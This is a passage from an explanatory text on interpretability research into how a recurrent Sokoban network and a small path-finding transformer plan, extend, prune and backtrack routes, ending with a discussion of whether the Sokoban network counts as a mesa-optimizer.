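The arrows are limited evidence of commitment because the probe gives only one of five answers for each square. It draws a single arrow even if "left" and "down" have nearly equal scores, so an arrow that turns from left to down may mark a real change of plan or only a small change in those scores. The map can still show two rival routes if they run through different squares, but a map with only one route does not prove that the network has suppressed the others.

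### A rising score is not a retraction

To test whether the network's plans improve over time, Bush and colleagues made it stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels and read its plan after each of the 15 ticks. They compared each plan with what the network went on to do. On average, the match improved over the 15 ticks at every layer.

That is refinement, and it could happen without the network ever withdrawing anything. Suppose that the right plan has eight arrows, and that we score a plan by

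F1 = 2 × right / (2 × right + wrong + missing)

where "wrong" counts arrows on squares that should have none. The table compares a network that only adds arrows with one that also erases some.

| Tick | Only adds | F1 | Adds and erases | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 right | 0.40 | 4 right, 4 wrong | 0.50 |
| 2 | 5 right | 0.77 | 6 right, 2 wrong | 0.75 |
| 3 | 8 right | 1.00 | 8 right | 1.00 |

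The two sets of scores rise similarly, and averaging over a thousand levels would hide the difference further. To detect retraction, an experimenter would have to count the arrows that vanish or change direction at each tick. The score also measures how well the plan matches what the network later does, not whether the plan works, so a network that stuck to a losing plan would score well.

Later studies of similar players have mostly produced more curves of this kind. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent Sokoban networks that make only one pass through their layers per move. They applied probes like those of Bush and colleagues to a two-layer network and a four-layer one, and set the probes so that about 93% of the player moves they reported were correct. At first the probes found more of the coming moves in the four-layer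 network, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few moves and played almost equally well. A plan can therefore fill in across moves as well as within one, and a shallow network can make up for having fewer layers by continuing the computation over later moves. But the curves measure the share of future moves that the probe has found so far, which would rise just as well if no arrow ever disappeared.

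In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) built a different kind of player, a transformer that applies the same block repeatedly until its choice of move settles. With each loop, future optimal pushes became easier to predict from its activations, and in games it won, it used more loops when more pushes remained. The number of loops is close to the measure of thinking time that would distinguish a walker from a wave. But this result doesn't distinguish them, because the number of remaining pushes is the length of the solution, and both take longer when the solution is longer.

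An experiment by Bush and colleagues has the same limitation. They built levels in which the player starts next to a box that it can push straight onto a target. That target is in the mouth of a corridor, and the last box and target are at the far end, so making that push first shuts the player out. The network needed no thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels with corridors two squares long, but three when the corridors were fourteen squares long. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the network uses the extra steps to search deeper. But the player has to walk down the corridor to win, so the corridor is part of the solution and not a dead end. The network needed about three more steps for twelve more squares, or one step for every four squares, which one would also expect if information spread back from the far end at a steady pace.

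The same levels do provide an unusually clear case of revision. In the five that Bush and colleagues illustrate, the network makes the tempting push and loses if it has no extra time, so the early plan was one it would have carried out and not a quirk of the probe. With extra time, a path grows backwards from the far box until it reaches the mouth of the corridor, and then the arrows change so that the player pushes the nearby box out of the way. The timing suggests that the path's arrival caused the change, but the network did not have to follow the bad plan to a dead end first.

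### Writing a different plan into the network

For their main interventions, Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels with a short and a long route for the player to reach the boxes, and 25 with a short and a long route for pushing one box to its target. Rotating and reflecting each level gave 200 of each type. The network normally takes the short route. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares along the short route, and they added the vector for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size.

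| Success rate (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path, probe vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's path, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The plan influences what the network does, which satisfies the third condition. The effect is weaker in harder and more realistic levels. Taufeeque and colleagues could redirect a box as intended in 49% of cases, or 83% if they counted success in any of the three other directions. This is partly because the network tended not to follow edits that would obviously jam a box. The network usually went back to a better plan when the experimenters stopped editing.

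The unedited squares around the old arrow could restore it without the network evaluating the new one. The old arrow's return therefore doesn't establish that the network rejected the inserted plan because it was bad.

An experiment in the appendix to Bush and colleagues' paper gives more direct evidence of what causes a revision. It uses another 200 levels with a tempting push at the mouth of a corridor, none of which the network solves without thinking time. In one version, the researchers left the plan for the box unchanged and wrote in only that the player would step into the corridor. Doing this at the middle layer often led the network to solve the level. Writing in the better push worked well at the top layer, but at the middle layer it worked no better than a random vector. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between plans at the middle layer, or between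 plans at the middle and top layers, and updates the boxes' routes at the top layer.

This result is causal, since information about the player's path changed what happened to a box. But the experimenters repeated the edit at every tick from the start, so the tempting plan may never have formed, in which case the network would have had nothing to retract. They also added a signal instead of blocking the network's own, so the third of the four questions remains unanswered.

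### Routes that disappear

The examples of revision come from handcrafted levels. In one of the five that illustrate impossible routes, the first plan sends a box down a corridor to the nearest target. The box would block the corridor, and the player could not reach the side it needs to push from. Within the first six ticks, the arrows change to a longer route that avoids the corridor.

Another five examples show boxes changing targets. In one, two boxes have routes to the leftmost target for the first three ticks. The upper box cannot reach any other target. Over the next two ticks, the lower box's route changes to end at a target at the top of the board. This replaces one route with another for the lower box, but it looks more like pruning if we consider the leftmost target, because the plan had assigned both boxes to that target and the conflict was still unresolved.

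The captions describe the network as "realizing" that a route is infeasible. But in the corridor example, the longer route may just take more ticks to join up and then replace the infeasible one, as the lower-weight path did in the Bellman-Ford example. Walling off the longer route from the beginning could separate the two explanations. If the infeasible route still disappeared, competition from the longer one could not be the reason.

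Ten chosen examples also don't show how often this happens. To judge whether the network drops routes because they would fail, we would need to know how many failing routes it keeps and how many good ones it drops. At least some arrows disappear for other reasons. Bush and colleagues also gave the network boards with no player on them, and it still formed routes from boxes to targets. On some of these boards, after many steps, it lost the whole plan and represented nothing in its place, which they call "an unexplained curiosity".

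Taufeeque and colleagues describe a similar change in a level where the plan for one box first goes down and right and later takes a different route, though they found no sign that the network held both plans at once. Bush and colleagues also saw a box change targets in a network with 24 successive blocks and no recurrence, where the plan changed from block to block instead of from tick to tick. More recently, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it plans, but withheld the findings of Bush and colleagues. The agents recovered 8.33 of 11 findings on average. They did better on what the probes can read than on how plans form, and they did not discover that the network searches from both ends.

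### Walls that appear and vanish

In another set of levels, the experimenters added a wall after the network's first step, blocking the route it had planned for a box. In all five examples, the old route disappeared and a new one replaced it over the following steps. The cause of the change is much clearer here than in the other examples, because the plan was workable until the wall blocked it.

However, the network receives the current board at every tick, so a rule that keeps recomputing routes from it would also find a way round the new wall, without storing any alternatives. Backtracking requires returning to an option left open earlier, and the arrows don't show whether the activations encoded the second route before the wall appeared.

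Removing a wall is a useful comparison because it opens a shorter route without blocking the old one. The network switched to the shorter route in three examples and kept to the longer one in two. A process that always chose the best available route would have switched in all five. This seems to suggest that the network keeps a working plan until that plan fails.

The timing weakens that reading. All the added walls appeared after the first step, when the plan was only three ticks old, but the walls that vanished did so at different times. The network formed a new plan in both cases where a wall vanished after the first step, in one of the two after the second, and not in the one after the third. The age of the plan may therefore matter more than whether it still works. Bush and colleagues conjecture similarly that the network marks some routes as complete and stops looking for better ones.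 Five examples cannot settle this, but adding walls later in the game would help. If late walls made the network change its plan and late openings did not, the plan's failure would have a special role in prompting revision.

Even then, the experimenter would know only which event outside the network led to the change. Finding the failure signal inside the network requires looking in finer detail than the probes do, since they combine 32 numbers into a single arrow. Taufeeque and colleagues later examined individual channels that directly represent how strongly a box or the player tends to move in a given direction.

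## The Sokoban network: how its weights extend and prune a plan

A probe can show that a route has vanished from the Sokoban network's plan, but finding what removed it requires tracing the change back to the weights. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting learned search* for the DRC(3,3) network, which their group had trained earlier. Their paper is the first version of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The network is small enough for work this detailed. In a conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they put it at 1.28 million weights, about a hundredth of the size of the 2019 language model GPT-2 small.

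### A map for each direction

Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. The values of one of these numbers across all the squares form a map of the board, called a *channel*. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and could label all but 21.

Twenty of them each stand for one direction in which the player might push a box. A strong value at some square in a box-right channel means that a box on that square will go right. Ten more channels do the same for the player's own moves, and 29 combine several directions. These 59 are the *path channels*. The remaining 37 mostly record where the boxes and targets are, pick out the player's next move, or have no label. (Some path channels use large negative numbers to mean "yes". Below, "positive" always means in favour of a move and "negative" means against it.)

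The labels passed two tests. In the first, the researchers edited the channels at 10,000 moments from games to make the player do something else. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for their earlier box probe. Editing the player channels worked in 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe. The player channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the researchers did not limit the test to those moments.

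In the second test, the researchers looked for the channels that carry the plan from one move to the next. They erased all information older than the previous view of the board from a group of channels. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because doing it to a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%.

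The path channels come in short-term and long-term versions. The short-term channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and the long-term channels cover roughly the forty after that. This allows two boxes to cross the same square in different directions. If the first box will go right and the second down, a long-term channel stores "down" while the short-term "right" suppresses the short-term "down". Once the player has pushed the first box, "right" switches off and "down" moves into the short-term channel.

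An arrow can change direction because the plan has moved to its next stage. Arrows also disappear after every push, when the new view of the board erases the move the player just made. Neither is a retraction, so an experimenter who counts vanished arrows has to exclude both.

### How a path grows

A *kernel* is a small grid of weights, the same everywhere on the board, that computes a new value for each square from the values around it. The first kernels to act take the board itself as input and start the plan from both the boxes and the targets. In a box-right channel, they activate squares a little to the right of each box, where a push to the right would take it, and squares a little to the left of each target, from which a box pushed right would reach the target.

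*Linear extension kernels* then lengthen these segments. If a square in the box-right channel is active, the forward kernel activates the square to its right and the backward kernel the square to its left. *Turn extension kernels* pass activation between channels, for example from box-right to box-down, so that a path can turn. The linear kernels have larger weights than the turn kernels, so a path turns only when it can't continue straight.

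These kernels extend a path into walls and past its target. The kernels that read the board and the channels that record targets cancel the excess and stop the path by adding a negative amount to the path channels wherever there is an obstacle, a box or a target.

This pattern comes partly from averaging. Taufeeque and colleagues also plotted the individual kernels that connect box-down channels to one another. Many have the expected pattern, but most do not.

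### How a path shrinks

The network removes a path with the same kernels that extend it. When a kernel multiplies a neighbour's value by a positive weight, the result has the same sign as that value, so negative values spread in the same way as positive ones. If the far end of a path becomes negative, the backward kernel carries the negative value towards the start, and if the start becomes negative, the forward kernel carries it towards the end.

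The negative values come from a detail of the design. A channel's value at a square is

h = o · tanh(c)

where c is the number in the store, tanh squeezes it to between −1 and 1, and o is a gate that controls how much of it gets out. In a standard LSTM, o lies between 0 and 1, so it can shrink a value but not reverse it. In this network, o can also be negative, and it is strongly negative on walls. The formula would allow a wall square to stay near zero until a path runs into it, since a negative number times almost nothing is still almost nothing. In that case the network would find out that a route is blocked by trying to extend it.

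Another set of kernels subtracts each direction's short-term value at a square from the short-term values of the other directions at that square. The strongest direction therefore suppresses the rest, which Taufeeque and colleagues call a *winner-takes-all* mechanism. The long-term channels are not part of this mechanism, so long-term plans don't interfere with short-term ones.

To test the mechanism, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes for a box: down then right, or right then down. Both routes were present by the second tick. By the end of the second move, the "down" channel dominated because it reinforces itself slightly more than the "right" channel. When they set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active. This result is better evidence that the network commits to one route than a probe's arrows are.

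A toy junction, with invented numbers and a far simpler rule than the network's, shows how the pieces work together. A box at J can either go straight through P and Q to a wall at W, or turn. At every tick, each square's value for going straight becomes 0.2 plus the value that the next square along the straight path had one tick before. The value for turning stays at 0.4. At J, the larger value suppresses the smaller. At tick 1, the path reaches the wall, and W's value drops from 0 to −0.5.

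| Tick | W | Q | P | Straight, at J | Turn, at J | Winner at J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | straight |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | straight |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | straight |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | straight |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | turn |

The negative signal travels back one square per tick and changes the winner when it reaches J. J has no record of a wall and only receives a lower number from P. The turn's value of 0.4 did not have to be restored, because it was there throughout and was suppressed only by the competition.

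The winner changes three ticks after the path hits the wall because the wall is three squares from J. If the wall were thirty squares away, the change would take thirty ticks. In the Bellman-Ford example with optimistic guesses, the arrow turned away after the same number of rounds however long the dead end was. The rule here is just as local, but its delay grows with the length of the dead end, as a walker's would. Thinking time can therefore show whether a process commits to one branch before it knows the result, but not whether it works by a local rule.

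### The backtrack level

The clearest case of pruning in the real network comes from a level that Taufeeque and colleagues call the "backtrack level". It is 20 by 20 squares, four times the area of the training boards. The network's last layers only work on boards of the original size, so the researchers replaced them with a small probe that picks the next move.

The path grows backwards from the target, so each new square is one that the box would cross earlier. At a square marked D1, the path can continue straight up or turn left. An upward extension marks squares from which the player would push the box down, and a leftward one marks squares from which the player would push it right. The linear kernel, which extends the path straight, is stronger than the turn kernel, so the path continues upwards as "box-down" until it meets a wall at D2. There it turns left into a box-right channel and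 continues until it meets another wall at D3.

At D3, the gate is strongly negative, which makes the value in the box-right channel strongly negative too. A box travelling to the target would reach D3 before D2, so the forward kernel carries this value from D3 back towards D2. "Box-down" then weakens at D1, "box-right" replaces it there, and the path grows along the new route until it joins the path coming from the box. In the talk's illustrations, the path is stuck at D3 in step 5, and the working route is in place by step 9, twelve ticks later.

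To test whether the negative value caused the change, the researchers made the activations on the wall squares near D3 positive by replacing them with their absolute values. The network then planned a path straight through the wall instead of backtracking.

The studies of vanishing arrows included no such experiment, so the answer to the third question is much closer to yes for this level than for any of the routes that Bush and colleagues filmed.

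The experiment does more than block the failure signal, though, because changing −0.5 to +0.5 also adds support for the straight route. If the turn in the toy junction had 0.8 in its favour instead of 0.4, it would beat the straight route's 0.6 even without a signal from the wall. But with W at +0.5, the straight route would rise to 1.1 and win. The intervention could therefore preserve a bad plan even where the failure signal had made no difference. Setting the wall squares to zero would have been a cleaner test.

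### The test on 512 levels

One level could be a special case, so Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the intervention on moments from 512 levels. They looked for squares in a plan that lost more than half of their activation in a single step, just after a neighbouring square had been negative in the same channel. They then made that neighbour positive and counted a success if the plan square no longer lost activation. The intervention succeeded in 85.1% of cases (±5.0 points) for long-term channels and 48.9% (±3.3 points) for short-term ones.

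The test measures only the effect of one square on the next. It doesn't measure whether the whole route would have survived, whether another route would otherwise have replaced it, or whether the player would have moved differently. It also includes only squares that lost activation next to a negative neighbour. Judging how reliable the pruning is would also require knowing how often a plan ignores a negative neighbour and how often pruning removes a route that would have worked.

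Taufeeque and colleagues explain the gap between the two figures by noting that the winner-takes-all competition, and rules that keep boxes out of places where they would get stuck, also produce negative values in short-term channels. They expect that filtering out these cases would raise the lower figure. That is plausible, but until someone does it, the lower figure also means that in about half of the short-term cases, something other than the neighbour was enough to bring the plan square down. The short-term channels lead to the player's next move, so an observer would most often see an arrow vanish there.

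The box-right channel in the backtrack level is a long-term channel, but the competition takes place among the short-term channels. A full explanation of the level therefore has to connect the two, with a path losing its long-term support and then losing the competition. The long-term channels do feed the short-term ones, as the example of two boxes crossing one square shows, but the 512-level test does not measure the effect on the short-term competition.

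### Good routes lost and bad routes kept

The competition can also remove a valid route. In one experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two partial routes from a box to a target into the network's starting activations, a left one of 13 steps and a right one of 7, each with two squares still to fill. Both routes reached the target, but the left one had a higher activation there because its last stretch was straight, so the network kept it and pruned the shorter one. When the left route had three squares to fill and the right one still had two, the network kept the right one.

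In the first race, the shorter route's activation fell because a rival's was higher, not because the route had failed. This is retraction without a failure signal, and in a recording of the activations it would look just like the pruning at D1. In ordinary play, the network appears to prefer short routes because paths grow one square at a time, so a shorter path usually joins up first. When the researchers removed this head start in the race, the preference disappeared.

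The network also fails when levels are too large. It solves zigzag levels only up to 15 by 15 squares, and it solves the backtrack level at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40. In large levels, the activations fade as the path gets longer, and a plan cannot extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. The network was trained only on 10 by 10 boards, where stronger kernels were not necessary.

The researchers partly fixed this by multiplying the weights that update and maintain the activations by 1.2. The network then solved zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 and the backtrack level at 40 by 40. With a factor of 1.4, however, its plan for the large backtrack level got stuck in a loop. The network could no longer backtrack and try other paths, and the activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically from step to step.

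Simple arithmetic suggests why the range is so narrow. If each square passes on 0.9 of its value, a signal of 1 shrinks to 0.12 after twenty squares. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the 0.9 to 1.08, and the signal grows until tanh limits it. But if the squares form a loop, a signal that grows on the way round will also sustain itself, and a negative value from a wall may be too weak to break it. The numbers 0.9 and 1.08 are made up, and the real network has many kernels instead of one. Still, a signal strong enough to cross a large board could easily be too strong to withdraw. A programmed depth-first search avoids this problem because its rule for backtracking works equally well at any depth.

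Moving the player by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle sometimes changes which route the network picks, even though neither change makes the new route better. Taufeeque and colleagues also can't explain when the network switches from one box to another and back.

These findings come from a single trained network in the first version of the paper. The researchers were fairly confident that they would hold for any DRC(3,3) trained on Sokoban by the same kind of method, mainly because several groups had independently trained such networks and found similar performance and similar gains from extra thinking time. Those similarities are weak evidence that another network would share the details, such as sending negative values back along a blocked path, because a network with quite different kernels might also improve with extra time.

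### Backtracking, or a network settling down

The backtrack level can be read as showing a search that tries a route, fails and tries another, and the case for this reading follows the four questions closely. The competition at D1 commits the network to going up. The path's collision with D3 then produces a negative value, and the turn replaces the upward route and leads to a solution. When the researchers reverse the negative value, the bad plan survives. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this in the abstract of the published version as pruning "the last few steps" of the path and letting another plan emerge.

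On the other view, the same kernels constantly spread positive and negative values in every direction until the values stop changing, and nothing turns back. The first version comes close to this view. A conventional program stores a plan's value as a number and can overwrite it, but Taufeeque and colleagues write that in this network the value is "the result of an equilibrium rather than a variable assignment".

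Other systems of this kind also find routes, but no one says they search. *A biologically inspired neural net for trajectory formation and obstacle avoidance* describes a neural map that forms a pattern of activity containing the shortest collision-free path. The pattern changes if a target or an obstacle moves. If a route became blocked, arrows read from such a map would turn away from it, as the Sokoban network's arrows do.

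An even more similar example comes from the start of the same research project. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* is a short post about a network trained on small mazes. From the network's output on a larger maze, the author concluded that it uses a form of dead-end filling, which spreads negative "paint" from the dead ends and positive paint from the start and goal. The paint stops at a junction until all but one of the branches have filled.

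The maze network and the Sokoban network both spread good and bad values by a local rule. But the maze network, if the post is right about it, doesn't choose a branch at a junction until the results have come in, so it has no choice to undo. The Sokoban network chooses a branch at D1 based on a bias toward straight lines, before any information has come back from D3. That choice is sometimes wrong, and the network then has to undo it.

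This is a reason to favour the first reading, at least for the backtrack level. The kernels are local and fixed, but that does not rule out search, because a computer running depth-first search also consists of simple parts that respond only to the signals reaching them. The winner-takes-all kernels also single out a candidate, which propagation does not do. So although this network prunes by propagation, the whole process of committing, extending and pruning is more than propagation.

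The case is weakest on whether the network stores the alternative it hasn't tried. Davis and colleagues' theorem prover kept its untried option on tape and read it back. In the Sokoban network, the turn at D1 may be a stored option, or the turn kernel may recompute it at every tick, as the steady 0.4 in the toy junction suggests. There is a hint of storage in the researchers' informal notes on individual channels. One long-term channel seems to hold alternative paths as well as the chosen one, and removing it led to slightly longer solutions on some levels. If the network only recomputes the option, it would still backtrack in practice, but it would need the board to find its alternatives again. This works in Sokoban because the whole board is always in view.

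### Four components of search

Taufeeque and colleagues cite backtracking as evidence of search, but they also look in the network for counterparts of the four components they say a search algorithm needs: states, a transition model of how actions change them, a heuristic for what to expand next and a value function for choosing a plan.

The transition model is the most convincing. The extension kernels encode that a push moves a box to the neighbouring square, and the stopping signals rule out pushes into walls. The published abstract makes a weaker claim than the first version, describing the kernels as representing "part of" a learned transition model.

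Whether the network represents states is more doubtful. In a textbook search of Sokoban, a state is a complete position of the player and all four boxes, and each push creates a new one. The network represents each box separately and has no unified state. It has arrows for where each box will go, but the researchers found no sequence of future positions of the whole board. Planning with four separate maps of routes takes far less room than representing every combination of the four boxes' positions, but a conflict between boxes has to show up as interference between arrows.

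The counterpart of the heuristic includes a preference for straight lines and a tendency to extend paths towards boxes and targets when these are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. Taufeeque and colleagues also use "heuristic" for the effects of channels they couldn't label, some of which seem to matter in difficult levels. Calling these effects heuristics doesn't explain much until somebody works out what the channels do.

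The value function is the most disputed of the four. Taufeeque and colleagues identify it with the activations in the path channels, because these rise when a path connects, fall when it hits an obstacle and determine which direction wins. In the talk, they call it only "sort of a value function", which seems right. A value function should estimate how good an outcome is, but these activations also depend on how straight the path is and how far it has come. In the race, they ranked a 13-step route above a 7-step one.

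They do help explain why the group's previous study found no probe for the value of each plan. If the first version is right, there may be no such value to find, because the network compares directions one square at a time and may never add up the value of a whole route.

The list is too broad to be a test of search, though. Bellman-Ford would pass on all four items, since it has states (the places), a transition model (the corridors and their costs), a rule for what to expand (everything, every round) and a value function (the distances). The list is useful for describing what a network has learned, but it can't settle whether the network is searching or propagating. The commitment at D1 and its withdrawal are better evidence on that question.

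### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Before they analyzed the network's internals, Taufeeque and colleagues announced in *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024) that they had replicated "the mesa-optimizer" of Guez and colleagues. They cited its improvement with extra thinking time, which was thin evidence. In *Interpreting learned search*, they have much stronger evidence. They point to an internal planning process and a learned value function, and conclude that there are mesa-optimizers that act as agents. They contrast this with an earlier argument that transformers are mesa-optimizers when they fit a linear regression to the examples in their input. They consider such transformers hardly agentic.

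The definition by Hubinger and colleagues requires both internal search and an explicit objective. The network arguably meets the first requirement, at least where it commits to routes and withdraws them. The second is harder to establish. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the *mesa-objective*, which the system actually uses to choose, from the *behavioural objective*, which an observer could infer from what it does. Only the mesa-objective counts, because any object, even a brick, has a behavioural objective of some sort.

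The preference for short routes shows why the distinction matters here. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, and the network tends to take short routes in ordinary play, so an observer would include "be quick" in its behavioural objective. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations in the path channels don't encode length at all, and that short routes usually win only because they connect first. The network therefore doesn't score its plans on speed. They present this as a harmless mismatch between the training reward and the learned value. It also means that the network doesn't explicitly represent part of what training rewarded.

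The remaining element is the goal of getting boxes onto targets. The network represents the targets, and the kernels start paths from them, so their positions guide the planning directly. Whether this amounts to an explicit objective depends on how strictly one defines the term. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* uses a loose definition. It calls the maze network "technically a learned optimizer" because the network can connect any two points, but adds that the network's range of goals is too limited to tell us much about more capable systems. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay on the definition, says that whether a network is a mesa-optimizer depends on whether one can categorise what it does as optimization, planning or search with an objective, and finds this very hard to answer for most networks.

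The Sokoban network is one of the few where the question is specific enough to test. If the target channels hold an objective that the rest of the network uses to plan, then writing a false target into them should make the same kernels build a path to an empty square, prune the branches that don't reach it, and lead the player to push a box there. If the player didn't act on the false target, or the network no longer formed a coherent plan, the goal would be spread through the kernels and hard to separate from the planning. The definition would then fit the network much less well, however good its planning is.

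## A transformer that finds paths in trees

The Sokoban network has to select which way to extend a path before it has computed where the path leads. Brinkmann and colleagues reverse-engineered a network that also builds its paths backwards from a goal, but in their task there is only one way to extend the path at each step.

The task uses a tree of 16 numbered nodes. One node is the *root*, and every other node has exactly one *parent*. No node has more than two children, and a node without children is a *leaf*. The researchers generated trees at random and picked one leaf in each as the goal. They gave the network a shuffled list of the tree's 15 links, then the goal and the root, and trained it to write out the path from root to goal, one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. There are more than 10¹⁹ such trees,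 so the network can't have memorised the answers.

The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each one, called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads these lists and adds its results to them. In each layer, *attention heads* copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a second part processes each token separately.

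This transformer has six layers with one attention head each. It runs through them once for every node it writes, so any change of plan before it writes the next node would have to happen between layers. The design allows this because a later layer can cancel an earlier layer's contribution by adding its negative.

### Climbing one parent per layer

One of the example trees in the paper has 9 as its root and 11 as its goal. It has two branches:

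9 – 1 – 5 – 13 – 15 – 0 – 6 – 12 – 10 – 11

9 – 7 – 8 – 14 – 4 – 3 – 2

The only fork is at the root, so only the first step, from node 9 to either node 1 or node 7, is hard. A depth-first walker that tried node 7 first would make six moves down to node 2, six back to the root, and nine more to the goal.

The transformer starts from the goal. Each link in the list is a pair of tokens, parent first. The head in layer 1 copies the parent onto the child's token, so that token holds the whole link. It also copies the goal to the last token, where the transformer will write its next node. A probe used to read the link from the child's token had an F1 score of 0.11 before this layer and 1.00 after it. For the goal at the last token, the score rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

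From layer 2 on, the head finds the link whose child is the node it has just reached and copies that link's parent to the last token. Brinkmann and colleagues call this a *deduction head*.

| Layer | Link the head finds | Path held at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none, copies the goal | 11 |
| 2 | 10 → 11 | 10 – 11 |
| 3 | 12 → 10 | 12 – 10 – 11 |
| 4 | 6 → 12 | 6 – 12 – 10 – 11 |

With five layers left after the first, the network can climb at most five links this way. To test whether it does, the researchers used *causal scrubbing*, a strict form of activation patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that has the same node at the relevant height. For layer 3, this means any tree in which 12 is two links above the goal. If the head writes only that node, the swap should do no harm. They measured how much of the network's advantage over random guessing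 survived:

recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

where L is the loss, a measure of error. For paths of up to five links, the network kept close to 100% of its performance. On longer paths, the first four heads still behaved as expected, but swapping the output of the last two made the network confidently wrong.

The researchers also trained a linear map to guess the next node from what each layer had computed so far, and drew the leading guesses on the tree. When the climb moves from 10 to 12, it keeps 10 and adds 12 above it, which is a monotonic update. In the drawings, however, a new leading guess from one layer to the next could easily be mistaken for a change of plan.

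### When the path is longer than the climb

The path in the example has nine links, so a climb of five links can't connect the goal to the root. For such cases, the network uses spare tokens as working memory. These *register tokens* are commas and other tokens that carry no useful information, or whose information the network has already copied elsewhere. Each one stores a separate climb from some node in the tree, which runs at the same time as the main climb.

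The node a register token starts from depends mostly on the token's position in the text. For instance, the token at position 36 usually starts from node 6, but starts from another node if 6 is a leaf or has not appeared yet. The starting node can't depend on the goal, because the goal comes later in the text and a token can only receive information from earlier ones.

Suppose that one register token starts from 6 and another from 13 (these starting points are invented). After layer 4, the network holds three stretches of path:

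- last token: 6 – 12 – 10 – 11
- first register token: 13 – 15 – 0 – 6
- second register token: 9 – 1 – 5 – 13

The last layers join them where they overlap, at 6 and 13, and the network can read off that 1 comes after 9.

Brinkmann and colleagues used the attention patterns to work out which stretch each register token should hold. A probe recovered these stretches after layer 4 with an F1 score of 0.93. They then replaced the contents of the register tokens with those from another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four links, very little effect on paths of five, and a clear effect on longer paths. Even on the longer paths, the predictions did not depend on the register tokens alone.

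Part of the rest comes from a one-step look-ahead in layers 5 and 6. The two heads ignore the links that lead out of the current node. Every other link lowers the score of its child and raises the score of its parent. If each change counts as one point, a leaf elsewhere in the tree gets −1 and a node with one child gets 0. A child of the current node doesn't lose a point, so it gets 0 if it is a leaf and at least 1 if it has children. The network therefore favours moves to nodes that have children. This works well on long paths because they use up most of the 16 nodes and leave few for side branches. It doesn't help at the fork in the example, where 1 and 7 both lead further and get the same score.

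The look-ahead resembles a single round of dead-end filling. It marks down a bad option before the network has chosen anything, so it doesn't retract a choice either. Probes couldn't detect the current node's children after layer 4, but identified them with an F1 of 0.98 after layer 6. The researchers repeated the causal scrubbing but left unchanged what the last two heads read from the register tokens and the links, and this recovered most of the performance at all path lengths. The result fits their account, but it doesn't test what those two heads do with the information.

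These results describe one network, and only when the links are listed from the leaves up to the root. *Finding backward chaining circuits in transformers*, the researchers' own summary of the work, reports that the network does something slightly different when the list starts from the root. Each child's token can then receive information from the links above it, so the network climbs the tree from all 15 child tokens at once. Other networks the researchers trained had similar but not identical attention patterns. The researchers also suspect that having only one head per layer made this network easier to interpret than most.

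### Nothing to retract

The climb goes from 11 to 10 because 10 is the only parent of 11, and each later step up to the root also has only one option. The branch that ends at 2 doesn't affect the climb, however long it is. There were no rivals to suppress, so the answer to the first of the four questions is no. A network would make the same climb whether or not it could backtrack.

So we can learn very little about transformers from this network's lack of backtracking, because the task never required it to turn back. *Interpreting Planning in Transformers* (Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report on the same kind of network, called the climb itself "backtracking".

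The register tokens are a more complicated case. A token that started from node 4 would hold 7 – 8 – 14 – 4, which does not connect to the path to the goal, so the network would have to leave it unused. Producing several stretches and using the ones that fit is a little like generating candidates and choosing among them. If this is search, it is search without retraction, because the network never adopts the useless stretch.

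Working backwards through a tree leaves no choices because each node has a single parent and the network knows the goal. Working backwards doesn't remove choices by itself, as the Sokoban network's wrong turns show. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) hides the goal among the leaves of a tree, so it can be found only by exploring from the root, and constructs a transformer with two heads that does this by randomised depth-first search.

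In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) observe that the need for genuine search is "largely absent" in trees, so they study directed graphs, where routes can branch, loop and run into dead ends. They prove that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search on these graphs through gradient-based training, including how to return from dead ends, if it writes out every node it visits. Transformers can evidently learn to backtrack when a task requires it.

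### Choosing forwards

The same tree does contain choices when read from the root, and the network can't undo a wrong one. Once it has written 7, that token stays in its input, and the links from 7 lead only down to 2. The training answers contain only correct paths, so they give no example of how to write "go back". The network therefore has to do any comparing of branches before it writes the node.

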